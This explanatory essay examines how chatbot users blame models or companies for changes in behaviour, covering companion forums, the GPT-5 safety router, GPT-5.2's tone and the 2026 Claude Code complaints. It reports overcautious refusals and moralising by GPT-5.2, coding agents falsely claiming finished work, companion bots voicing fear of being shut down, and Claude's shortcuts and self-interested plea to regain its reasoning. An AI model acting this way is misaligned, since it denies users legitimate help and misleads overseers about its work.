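A better sign of whether users believe in a motive is how they respond to an explanation. If they learn that a faulty setting shortened the replies, users who were speaking loosely will probably stop talking about moods. Those who believed in a motive may ask who changed the setting, or why the company left it that way for three weeks. Their expectations are another sign. A user who really thinks the company is saving money should expect the shortest answers where long ones cost the most, and should be surprised by a long reply to an expensive task.

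A researcher could test much of this in one experiment. Participants would chat with a friendly model for a week and then, without warning, get a curt one. Some would read that the company had asked for brevity, some that a fault had caused the change, and some would read nothing. Everyone would explain the change in their own words before answering any questions about minds or intentions. Other people would then sort the explanations into reasons and causes, as Malle's coders did. If participants who had read about the fault still gave mostly reasons, it would be hard to explain that as just a manner of speaking.

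## Whom users hold responsible: the model or the company

A user who gets a dry, four-sentence reply from Claude could blame the model ("Claude has gone off me") or the company ("Anthropic has ruined Claude"). Where the user thinks the change came from, called the *locus of change*, seems to affect what they do next. Most of the evidence comes from people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and programmers and office workers may not think the same way.

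### The companion and the infrastructure

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone talks to as a particular character, usually with a name and a shared history. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies what people wrote on Reddit when a companion changed or disappeared. Many wrote as if there were three separate parties: themselves, the companion, and the infrastructure, meaning the model and platform the companion runs on. The paper calls this the *user-companion-infrastructure triangle*.

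In passing remarks, some users treated the companion as separate from the product it ran on. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one person wrote, as if the same companion had moved between products. Another described talking with a companion about upgrading "her memory", as though the memory belonged to her rather than to the product. Some people even separated the companion from the model that writes its lines, and took a generic answer to mean that the stock chatbot had interrupted.

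Users who explain a chatbot's behaviour by its beliefs and desires would normally have to conclude from a cold reply that its feelings have changed. But if they separate the companion from the software, they can suppose that the companion still wants to talk and that the company is stopping her. They can then treat the cold reply as evidence against the company.

The researchers collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit communities in January 2026, of which 307,717 still had usable text. They used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, to pick out posts about events that ended or disrupted a relationship with a companion, which left 86,551. They read about 800 of these closely, in rounds, until two rounds in a row turned up nothing new. Their method, grounded theory, builds categories from the material instead of testing categories chosen in advance. It is a good way to learn how people think, but it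 doesn't show how common each way of thinking is, and the researchers give no counts for the separate loci.

The count of 86,551 relevant posts is also unreliable. In a test on 500 random posts, GPT-5 mini picked out 68, or 14 percent, while the researchers picked out 50. In the full collection, it picked out 28 percent. The difference between 14 and 28 percent is too large to be chance, so the retrieved set may include many irrelevant posts. The categories are less affected because the researchers discarded irrelevant posts as they read.

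About 84 percent of the retrieved posts came from r/CharacterAI, a forum for an app on which users create characters for other people to talk to. The triangle omits these creators, though some users blame them. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, participants variously blamed the platform, the character's creator and themselves for unpleasant conversations. The forums are also mostly in English, and people may post what other members will like, which is not always what they privately think.

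### Four places to put the change

People who blamed the platform wrote about censorship, captivity and injury. One said a companion was "trapped behind the Safety Layer". These users usually still felt affection for the companion and saw it as an unwilling victim. They asked other users for help and tried repeatedly to get the old companion back.

Others thought the companion itself had changed. They wrote that it had lost the qualities that made it who it was, or that it had ended the relationship. They tended to look back on what they had lost and did not ask how to repair it. It can be hard to tell whom a writer holds responsible, though. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a post that begins, "My AI husband rejected me for the first time". This sounds like blame for the companion, but the post ends by saying that "they" had changed GPT-4o.

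A small minority saw the companion and the model as the same thing. One user had an "AI family" on GPT-4o and realised that a later model could inherit the family's memories, but "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with". Since these users saw no companion separate from the model to recover, they mostly accepted that it had become something else, as did those who thought the companion had changed.

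Finally, the user can be the one responsible, which in this study means they chose to end the relationship. One person made rules for staying away, including "no looking for a replacement character". People who had left by choice knew what had happened and who was responsible. They asked for less help and seemed more able to move on, even when leaving hurt.

Users can also blame themselves for a change in the chatbot's manner, as some did over GPT-4o's flattery. These users don't fit this fourth group because they had not ended anything, and the study barely covers them.

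The researchers first sorted posts by metaphor, such as death or lobotomy, but gave this up because the same word meant different things to different people. Some users wrote about a companion's death as final, while another reported having partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini. A search for posts containing "dead" would therefore not show how many people thought the companion was gone for good.

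### Why blaming the platform leads to rescue attempts

Users who blame the platform for a change in their companion tend to try to rescue it, while those who blame the companion tend to accept the change. Poonsiriwong and colleagues looked for people who thought a companion had changed of its own accord and that the change could be undone, but rarely found any. They explain that people who believe a companion has a will of its own also feel they should respect its choices, whereas a change made by the company isn't the companion's choice.

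Respect is probably only part of the explanation, since people often plead with human partners who leave them, and some plead with companions too. One man in the posts studied by Pataranutaporn and colleagues proposed to his companion, was refused, and kept courting her until she "relented". A simpler explanation is that a trapped companion might still be freed, whereas if the companion itself has changed, the old one no longer exists.

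Hope may also lead users to blame the platform, because someone who can't bear the loss has a reason to prefer the explanation in which the companion survives. The posts can't show whether the hope or the blame came first, since each shows one person at one moment. They also somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because people who want a repair ask for one and say what they think went wrong, while people who have accepted a loss write about the past or don't write at all.

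### The silenced companion in other studies

Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, found much the same among people whose companions ran on general-purpose chatbots. In late 2025, a few months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, they interviewed 13 people and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. They also ran a survey, keeping 43 of 502 responses after removing spam and poor answers. Twelve of the 13 interviewees saw the platform as a conduit for their companion. The other considered Claude itself the companion.

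Participants generally described model changes as outside forces acting on the companion, rather than as changes in what it wanted. They used words such as "censored" and "lobotomized". When they liked a change, some credited the companion. One respondent who preferred GPT-5 wrote that "he's no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Respondents also tended to see the companion as more autonomous after improvements such as a longer memory, and less autonomous after updates they disliked. This resembles the Knobe effect, but a few remarks and a small survey are weak evidence for the comparison.

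Survey respondents also rated how much various parties influenced the relationship. They put themselves first, then the companion, the company, the online community and their social circle. The difference between the companion and the company was not statistically significant, so their order may be due to chance. The ratings also measure influence on the relationship, which is different from responsibility for a change in it.

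Chatbots themselves may encourage the idea of a trapped companion. Several interviewees had received messages in which the companion said it was afraid of disappearing, and some took these as signs of a self-preservation instinct. But a model playing a devoted partner could easily produce such messages when told about an update, because they suit the character.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI from December 2024 to August 2025 and found that 16.73 percent, about 250 posts, were mainly about coping with model updates and loss. Of these, 27 percent described a rupture or bereavement, 21 percent compared versions of a model, and 22 percent, about 56 posts, reported that a companion's personality had drifted even though the version had not changed.

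Drift is a useful case because users notice a change without a launch to attribute it to. One user wrote that after time apart, a companion "feels kinda...different?" and offered no cause. A new system prompt, a changed memory or chance could each produce that impression. If users blame companies mainly because companies announce changes, they should blame companies less for drift, but the researchers did not break down the posts by whom the writers blamed.

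The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them used posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and two of them share two authors. The forum also bans discussion of whether AI is conscious. Members who think a companion chose to pull away may keep quiet about it, while blaming OpenAI breaks no rule. The ban could make blaming the platform look more common than it is.

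### What "lazy", "sulking" and "gaslighting" mean at work

People who use models for work also describe them in human terms, but none of these studies asked them what they mean by it. Some of these terms imply more intent than others.

A developer who calls a model lazy may only be describing unfinished work, with no theory about the cause. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 software developers, 41 percent said that coding agents (models that carry out a task in many steps, using other software) often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. An equal share said they often got over-engineered solutions, which are hard to explain by a dislike of effort.

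"Sulking" implies a feeling and a grievance against the user. Given the low ratings in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, most people who use the word are probably joking. "Gaslighting", in its strict sense, means deliberately making people doubt their memory or judgement. A chatbot that confidently denies an earlier answer can have that effect without anyone intending it. Users may also be accusing the company, if it insists that nothing has changed when they are sure that something has.

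Tone makes such words harder to interpret. Developers complaining about low-quality AI output in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) regularly used sarcasm and mock enthusiasm. Still, a forum full of complaints about a "lazy" model could influence whom readers blame, even if none of the writers meant the word literally. Freire and colleagues cite a finding by Petersen and Almor that presenting an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

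### In the moment and on reflection

People may respond to the chatbot during a conversation and blame the company afterwards. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would not be expected if people normally have the programmer in mind. A second experiment with an imagined person on a network gave a similar result. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself. A user may therefore swear at Claude over a bad answer and still hold Anthropic responsible for it.

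When researchers ask users who is responsible, the answer depends on what the chatbot did. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes interviews with 34 people, most of them young, about manipulative replies. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supported an answer with dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. The difference may be that a fake licence looks like something a company designed or allowed, while made-up references look like a known weakness of models. Users could see unfinished code as an error or as a way to save computing time.

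People can blame both the model and the company that made it. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to a story about harm barely changed how people judged the AI but lowered their ratings of the human user. People held the developer responsible even when they also gave the AI a leading role. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, found a similar mixture in Reddit posts about Grok 3, a chatbot model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users described Grok as having emotions and agency, and also discussed Musk's politics.

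Some people divide responsibility more finely than between the model and the company. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished the code, the programmer and the company's stakeholders. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), the more experienced users often blamed the person in the scenario for poor prompting. With coding tools, the fault may also lie in the software that connects the model to the user's files. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the share of tasks one coding agent solved fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent after a release. That release had changed how the software translated the model's requests to use tools, but a user could easily think the model had stopped trying.

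### How far the companion findings carry over

Work users and companion users overlap. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had first used a chatbot for job applications, work advice or writing, and none had set out to find a partner. The same update can also upset people for reasons of both work and companionship. Rahimzadeh and colleagues analysed 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI in general, and found that the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by about 10 percentage points around the release of GPT-5. Some people had lost a familiar companion, and others complained that their writing or coding routines no longer worked. Lai had also found this mixture in a smaller study of the #Keep4o protest.

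In the companion forums, the users most like people who use AI for work were probably those who called the chatbot "it" and cared mainly about whether it worked. They were more annoyed than bereaved, rarely thought a change was permanent, and asked whether other people had the same problem. They saw the chatbot as replaceable. A participant in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* reacted similarly to a badly behaved AI: "I would have actually gone to another model". For work users, accepting a change may often mean switching providers without much grief.

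Programmers may hold a belief similar to the idea that a company has trapped a user's AI companion. They can believe that a model is as capable as ever but that the company is holding it back, for example by giving it less time to think. They can believe this without feeling affection for the model or having a theory of its mind, and they are sometimes right, as users of GPT-5.2's Standard setting were in January 2026. This belief should also lead users to attempt something like a rescue, by demanding the old setting back instead of looking for a new tool. Nobody has yet tested whether programmers who blame the company are slower to switch than those who think the model itself has got worse.

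## What motives users ascribe to the company

Users who blame the company for a change in their chatbot usually have an idea of what it gains. Five motives come up repeatedly in forums and news reports: saving computing costs, selling more expensive plans, keeping people talking, avoiding lawsuits, and managing users for their own good. All five correspond to real pressures on these companies, but what users observe also has other explanations.

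It is hard to say which suspicion is most common. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to sort 57,419 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The largest topic, at 15.3 percent of posts, was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether people could still trust the company. Another 7.9 percent were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other interventions that altered the model. But these categories do not record motives, and a person can complain about a router without having a theory of why it exists.

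### Saving money and selling upgrades

Users who suspect the company of cutting costs usually start from an answer that is shorter, faster or shallower than they expected. A company with hundreds of millions of users can save a lot of money by shortening answers and reducing the time its models spend thinking. The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 made this theory easy to believe. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, but its router could pass their questions to weaker and cheaper ones. In data from Rahimzadeh and colleagues, the share of Reddit posts that complained of declining performance rose by 9.3 percentage points around the release, and some users suggested that OpenAI was deliberately deceiving them.

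Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that routing also lets a company keep using older models it has already paid to train, but that a good router is very hard to build. OpenAI said within days that it had fixed faults in its own router. A faulty router and one built to save money can give a user the same poor answer. Over many questions, the faulty router should sometimes send trivial requests to the expensive model, while the one built to save money should mostly err by sending hard requests to a cheap model. A single user sees too few of the router's choices to tell which kind it is.

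People who use companion apps often explain short answers differently from programmers, who might think of costs first. In the Reddit posts that *Technically Love* (2026) examines, writers who did not know what had happened tended to blame shorter and shallower replies on a model update or stricter censorship. One of them asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?" Many of these complaints followed what users saw as a tightening of the rules on sexual or violent role-play, so censorship was a ready explanation.

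A usage limit, or a better model at a higher price, can lead users to think the company wants to sell upgrades. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found that the share of posts about prices and limits rose by 7.1 percentage points after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Companies do give different models to people who pay different amounts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since October 2026 free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan have had GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats, while those on more expensive plans get GPT-6 Sol.

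On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan and emailed subscribers to its $200 plan about a cut to their usage limits for its work and programming tools. Those subscribers had some reason to think the company was pushing them towards the more expensive plan, but a company short of computing capacity might also cut its heaviest users' limits without hoping to sell them anything. OpenAI cancelled the cut a month later.

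Some users accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening Claude Code, which is different from selling a better model for more money. Someone who thinks that companies weaken an old model just before they launch its successor could cite *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026). The researchers questioned several chatbots every day. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers than usual. But neutral answers are not necessarily worse, and Anthropic may have been changing something to prepare for the launch.

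### Keeping people talking

When a chatbot flatters users, acts friendly or ends its answers with questions, some users infer that the company wants them to spend more time with it. The technology news site The Decoder argues that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT behave like an empathetic conversation partner, and that this was central to its rapid growth. But a company that only wanted to please its users could end up with much the same chatbot, and it could flatter them too much, as ChatGPT did in April 2025.

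The theory that a company changes its chatbot to keep people talking doesn't easily explain why the chatbot would become colder. Users who found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o could instead say that OpenAI was cutting costs, and when OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints, they could return to the engagement theory. Someone who holds both theories can explain a change in either direction, so no change of tone can count against their belief that the company acted for money. To test that belief, they would have to predict the next change before it happened.

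### Avoiding lawsuits and protecting users

When a model refuses requests, adds disclaimers or suddenly becomes cautious about feelings, users think the company is afraid of lawsuits. OpenAI had reason to fear them. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens* reports that the company began routing emotional requests to more restrictive models after incidents in which ChatGPT reportedly encouraged suicidal thoughts in young users. According to a timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful with mental health.

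Altman's explanation is also consistent with this caution. A company that cared only about lawsuits and one that cared only about its users would both make a chatbot more careful with users who mention suicide. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reports that more than 90 physicians across 30 countries had contributed to the company's research on how models should behave in mental health contexts. That suggests an effort to get the answers right, though it would also help the company in court.

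Other users accept that the company wants to protect them, and they object to being protected. They complain that a chatbot offers comfort they did not ask for, or that a more cautious model takes over when they mention their feelings. A company has a reason to treat everyone this way, because it cannot reliably tell which users are vulnerable and overlooking one could do serious harm. But users can also have the same experience because of an error. If software meant for people in crisis misclassifies an ordinary remark as distress, the company may never have intended to treat that user this way.

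### What suspicion does to an explanation

Once people suspect a hidden motive, they may reinterpret behaviour that they would otherwise have taken at face value. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) is an influential account of how this works in marketing. Consumers gradually develop theories about what marketers want, which tactics they use, and whether those tactics are effective and fair. They use this *persuasion knowledge* to decide how to respond to a sales attempt and to revise their opinion of the product and the seller. A customer may doubt a shop assistant's compliment after learning that the assistant works on commission, just as a user may doubt a chatbot's praise after reading that flattery brings people back.

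People do not always apply this knowledge. Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that its use depends on how easily a persuasive motive comes to mind and how much attention a person can spare, as the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise. A user with a deadline may simply enjoy the praise and see it as a tactic only later, while reading a forum. The experiments in *Vigilant Against Manipulation* suggest that other people's warnings could prompt this change of view. People who focus on possible gains are usually less vigilant than people who focus on avoiding losses, but they reacted similarly once primed to suspect manipulation.

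Suspicion can also make a well-meant message harm its sender. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems apply the model to practices like greenwashing, and argue that once customers suspect a company of such practices, its messages about its good works hurt it instead of helping. An AI company that announces a change "for your safety" runs a similar risk. The model fits announcements and flattery better than a dry, four-sentence answer, because hardly anyone would see such an answer as a sales pitch.

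In 1990, the psychologist Steven Fein and colleagues ran three studies on how suspicion affects the *correspondence bias*, the error of taking behaviour as a sign of someone's real attitudes even when the situation explains it. In the first study, some participants learned that a person had acted on instructions, while others had reason to suspect that the person was trying to ingratiate himself with somebody. *Ideological authenticity and the dynamics of suspicion* (2023) explains that the second group had reason to be suspicious because the person expressed the same opinion as someone with power.

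Participants who knew about the instructions still concluded that the person meant it, but suspicious participants resisted that conclusion. The second study had a similar result when the suspected motive was to get out of an unwanted job. The third study ruled out the possibility that suspicious people simply avoid drawing conclusions about character.

A possible ulterior motive apparently makes people question behaviour in a way that a constraint does not. This is a little odd, because an order explains what someone says at least as well as a wish to please does. If the same holds for companies, users who hear that a new law required a safeguard may still believe that the company cares about safety, while users who hear that the safeguard followed a lawsuit may not.

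Fein's suspicious participants did not simply assume the worst. He later found that suspicious people think harder about possible causes and draw a strong conclusion once further information makes the alternatives less likely. Many people on forums are far more certain, perhaps because they think they already have that information. Other experiments found that suspicion can make people judge someone more harshly even if they aren't convinced that the hidden motive had any effect, particularly when that person's actions could affect them. After seeing one act with an obvious ulterior motive, people also watch more closely for insincerity in general, so a user who catches a company hiding one change will probably examine its next announcement more carefully.

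### The safety router dispute

OpenAI had announced its safety router on 2 September 2025, writing that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the person had selected. The software developer Manton Reece (2025) called this a good change and regretted only that OpenAI had not made it earlier.

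Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages. ChatGPT switched models for a single message at a time, so one conversation could contain replies from more than one model. The replacement was GPT-5 or a stricter variant called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not mentioned in its announcement. ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch, and they could not turn the switching off. In the forum post *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user describes discovering that GPT-5 was answering while the screen still showed "GPT-4o". Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes a user who called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater".

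Users found the evidence in technical data about their chats. Somebody published the discovery on X on 27 September, and a user called Lex published an analysis of 48 exchanges the next day. According to Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the data showed that an "autoswitcher" had chosen the model and that gpt-5-chat-safety had replied. Some of the messages that triggered the switch were plainly harmless. Ordinary GPT-5 answered when Lex asked the chatbot to distil its last reply, but the safety model took over when Lex wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", using a pet name for the chatbot.

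Lex concluded that the router was policing affection rather than distress. The data are good evidence that the switch was real and that it caught harmless messages, but much weaker evidence about the rule behind it, because they come from one person's chats and the router may also have reacted to earlier messages. Lex was also using GPT-5's automatic mode, which is designed to choose between models, so people who had selected GPT-4o had a stronger complaint.

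Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X within a day of the discovery (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley compared the routing to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models.

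Lex accused OpenAI of contradicting itself because "sensitive and emotional topics" covers many more conversations than "acute distress". The accusation is not quite fair, since the September announcement gave acute distress as an example, not as the limit. Still, someone who welcomed the plan, as Reece did, would hardly have expected a compliment to trigger it.

The way people learned about the switch probably did more damage than the wording. Only someone who already suspected a switch would think to ask ChatGPT which model was active. OpenAI confirmed the switch only after users had found the evidence themselves, which made a protective aim look like an excuse. Turley gave no reason for leaving the switch unmarked. The reason could have been innocent, since a notice might upset somebody in distress, or OpenAI might not have built one yet for a system it was still testing. But subscribers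 were paying for a choice of models, and it was misleading to show them the model they had chosen while a different one answered, even if the router existed purely to protect people.

Users had also just learned that software was checking their messages for emotion. *The Sinister Attribution Error* (Kramer, 1994) draws on research showing that people who feel under scrutiny overestimate how much attention others pay them. They then take other people's behaviour too personally and become more distrustful. OpenAI's router worked automatically, but a user whose message it diverted could easily take that as a judgement on their state of mind. During a Reddit question session with OpenAI staff in November 2025, one user asked why the company was discriminating against "mentally ill & neurodivergent users".

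By then, according to The Decoder, some of the diverted answers carried the label "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", but users were still angry. The session drew more than 1,200 comments, most of the replies were sharply critical, and people complained that venting about work or describing a fight in Dungeons & Dragons could trigger the router. Secrecy was therefore only part of their complaint, because they wanted the model they had selected even when ChatGPT disclosed the switch. The word "mini" may also have encouraged the cost theory, because it suggests a smaller, cheaper model. The Decoder cautions that the forum attracts unusually engaged users and that most ChatGPT users never explore the choice of models.

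Not every user thought the switches were deliberate. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber reported that OpenAI's support staff had explained the safety routing, but still suspected a bug the company did not know about.

### GPT-5.2 and "Stop. Take a breath."

After GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, users soon offered several theories about its manner. One early user called it "Too corporate, too 'safe'" in a Reddit thread described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users*, which warned that unhappy people might be a vocal minority of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. KnowTechie reported that some people found the model curt and others thought it was judging them. In the OpenAI forum thread *The model is getting better technically, but worse experientially*, one person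 offered a less personal explanation: OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.2 as a model for professional knowledge work, so everyday conversation might feel different because it had not been the priority.

That explanation fits curtness better than it fits the best-known complaint, which was about unwanted comfort. The model told people to take a breath or stop spiralling, or assured them that they were not broken. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that users felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

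OpenAI largely conceded the point on 3 March 2026, when it released a replacement for the everyday version of the model. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), acknowledges that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and overbearing, and could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath.", refuse fewer harmless requests and moralise less before answering.

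In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user had not mentioned feeling broken. Such reassurance implies there was something to worry about, so people can hear it as an insult. In another example, a user wants trajectory calculations for a very long-distance archery scenario. The older model's answer opens with a refusal to help anyone hit a real target and ends with a question about whether the request is for a game, a story, physics or real archery.

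The model misjudged users' intent, treating a question about dating as a sign of distress and a question about arrows as a possible threat. Users who complained that ChatGPT assumed they were panicking had therefore described its behaviour accurately. The concession does not establish whether OpenAI looked down on them or feared a lawsuit. Training a model to respond gently to people in crisis could also make it gentle with everyone else, a side effect like the goblins.

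The new model's answer about San Francisco drops the opening line, and OpenAI praises it for getting straight to the point. But the answer still includes "You might not be the problem" further down, and it ends by describing the cause as usually a mix of things, not "a personal failure."

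## Whether users are right about the cause

The users who complained that GPT-5.2 comforted them when they didn't want it were right about its behaviour, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Other users think they notice changes that never happened. This is common because a model's responses vary even when the model hasn't changed.

### Bad days without a change

Suppose a coding model fails at 10 percent of tasks, and each user gives it ten tasks a day. Each user then gets an average of one failure a day. If failures are independent, the chances of zero, one and two failures in a day are 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387 and 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.194, respectively. These add up to 0.93, so the chance of three or more is 0.07.

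On any given day, about 7 percent of users see at least three times the usual number of failures from a model that has not changed. If the model has a million users, that is 70,000 people, and posts from a few hundred of them could fill a forum. Over thirty days, 89 percent of users would have at least one such day.

If an update does raise the failure rate to 15 percent, 18 percent of users will have three or more failures on a given day. Such a day is about two and a half times as likely as before, so having one is weak evidence of a change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, a user would need to record about 690 tasks before the update and 690 after it, which would take roughly ten weeks each.

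Real failures also cluster, because a hard project produces many of them, so bad runs are more common than in this calculation. Expectations change too. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, in which people get used to what first impressed them and start to notice the flaws. Someone impressed with a model may also start giving it harder work.

### Complaints about GPT-4 and other models

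OpenAI offered a similar explanation in July 2023, when many users were saying that GPT-4 had got worse. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at the company, denied that it had made the model dumber and suggested that heavier use led people to notice problems they had missed. A few days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which seemed to prove the users right. The researchers gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent.

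Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All the numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score perfectly by always answering "prime". They argued that the March version mostly answered "prime", while the June version mostly answered "not prime". The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such code as a failure even if it was correct.

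Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with as many composite numbers as primes. Accuracy still fell, from 84 percent to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve. They traced part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The critics were therefore right about the original test, but users had noticed a real change. A program that needed bare code broke in June, even if GPT-4 was as good at coding as ever. None of this showed why OpenAI's model had changed, or that anyone had intended the change.

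By December 2023, users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy and left tasks unfinished. OpenAI accepted that description but said the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". It added that it had not updated the model since 11 November and was looking into a fix. In January 2024 it released a version meant to reduce the problem.

A company's denial also may not rule out every change. The Decoder reported that when users complained about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, an Anthropic employee replied that the company had not changed the model or the software that runs it. The reply did not cover the system prompt, and Anthropic later began publishing its system prompts. The same year, 404 Media reported that people on Character.AI found their characters' personalities suddenly different. The company said that it had made no major changes, but that it was always testing small ones and some users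 might have been in a test. Those users could have been right about their own characters even if the company's statement was true.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can be checked much better because users kept detailed logs and the company eventually published an account with dates. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes heavy users who said that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. Many suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened ("nerfed") it to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model the company was testing.

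Users had some reason to think Anthropic was short of capacity. On 26 March an employee, Thariq Shihipar, announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster during peak hours on weekdays, "to manage growing demand for Claude". According to VentureBeat, he expected about 7 percent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before.

The most detailed complaint came on 2 April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that she said Claude contradicted requests and claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. Her team had searched months of logs for the reason, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (uses of other software, for example to read or edit a file). The same totals appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*,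 an analysis posted by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), which notes that Claude produced it from his data.

That analysis compares a good period, from 30 January to 12 February, with a bad one, from 8 to 23 March. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the good period and 2.0 in the bad one. The share of edits made to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6 percent to 34 percent.

The analysis also estimates how long Claude reasoned before acting. Anthropic began hiding this reasoning from users in early March, but each block of it still carried a signature, a string of characters. Where both were visible, the length of the signature had a 0.97 correlation with the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, a typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 600.

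These figures are much better evidence than a forum thread, but the comparison has problems. The team also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. The sharpest weekly fall in reading, from 21.8 files per edit to 6.3, came at the very start of the period counted as good. A script meant to catch Claude trying to stop early or dodge responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but its author had added the phrases it searched for after particular incidents, so it could hardly have caught much before them.

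The analysis links the decline to Anthropic hiding Claude's reasoning, and finds that the dates match "precisely". Its own estimates count against this, because the reasoning had already shrunk by two thirds in late February, before Anthropic hid any of it. Claude ended the analysis by pleading to get back its ability to think. The plea isn't evidence about the cause, because a model can't observe its own settings, and Claude acknowledged in the same note that it couldn't tell how deeply it was thinking.

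Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He thought two other changes were more likely to explain what users saw. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had been deciding for itself how much to reason about each task, a feature called adaptive thinking. In early March, Anthropic had also lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much Claude reasons, from high to medium. When people on X accused the company of secretly weakening Claude Code, Cherny answered, "This is false", pointing out that Anthropic had announced the lower setting in its list of updates and in a notice inside the tool. Shihipar denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. But many users had missed the announcement, and Nolan reports that subscribers using some of Anthropic's other apps couldn't change the setting.

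The effort setting did not explain every complaint. A research manager at Microsoft had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy". On the forum Hacker News, Cherny (bcherny) examined five conversations from another user and found that all had run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off. One person reported that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the conversations kept getting poor results. Others asked why Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's complaint on GitHub while its own engineer was investigating a possible fault.

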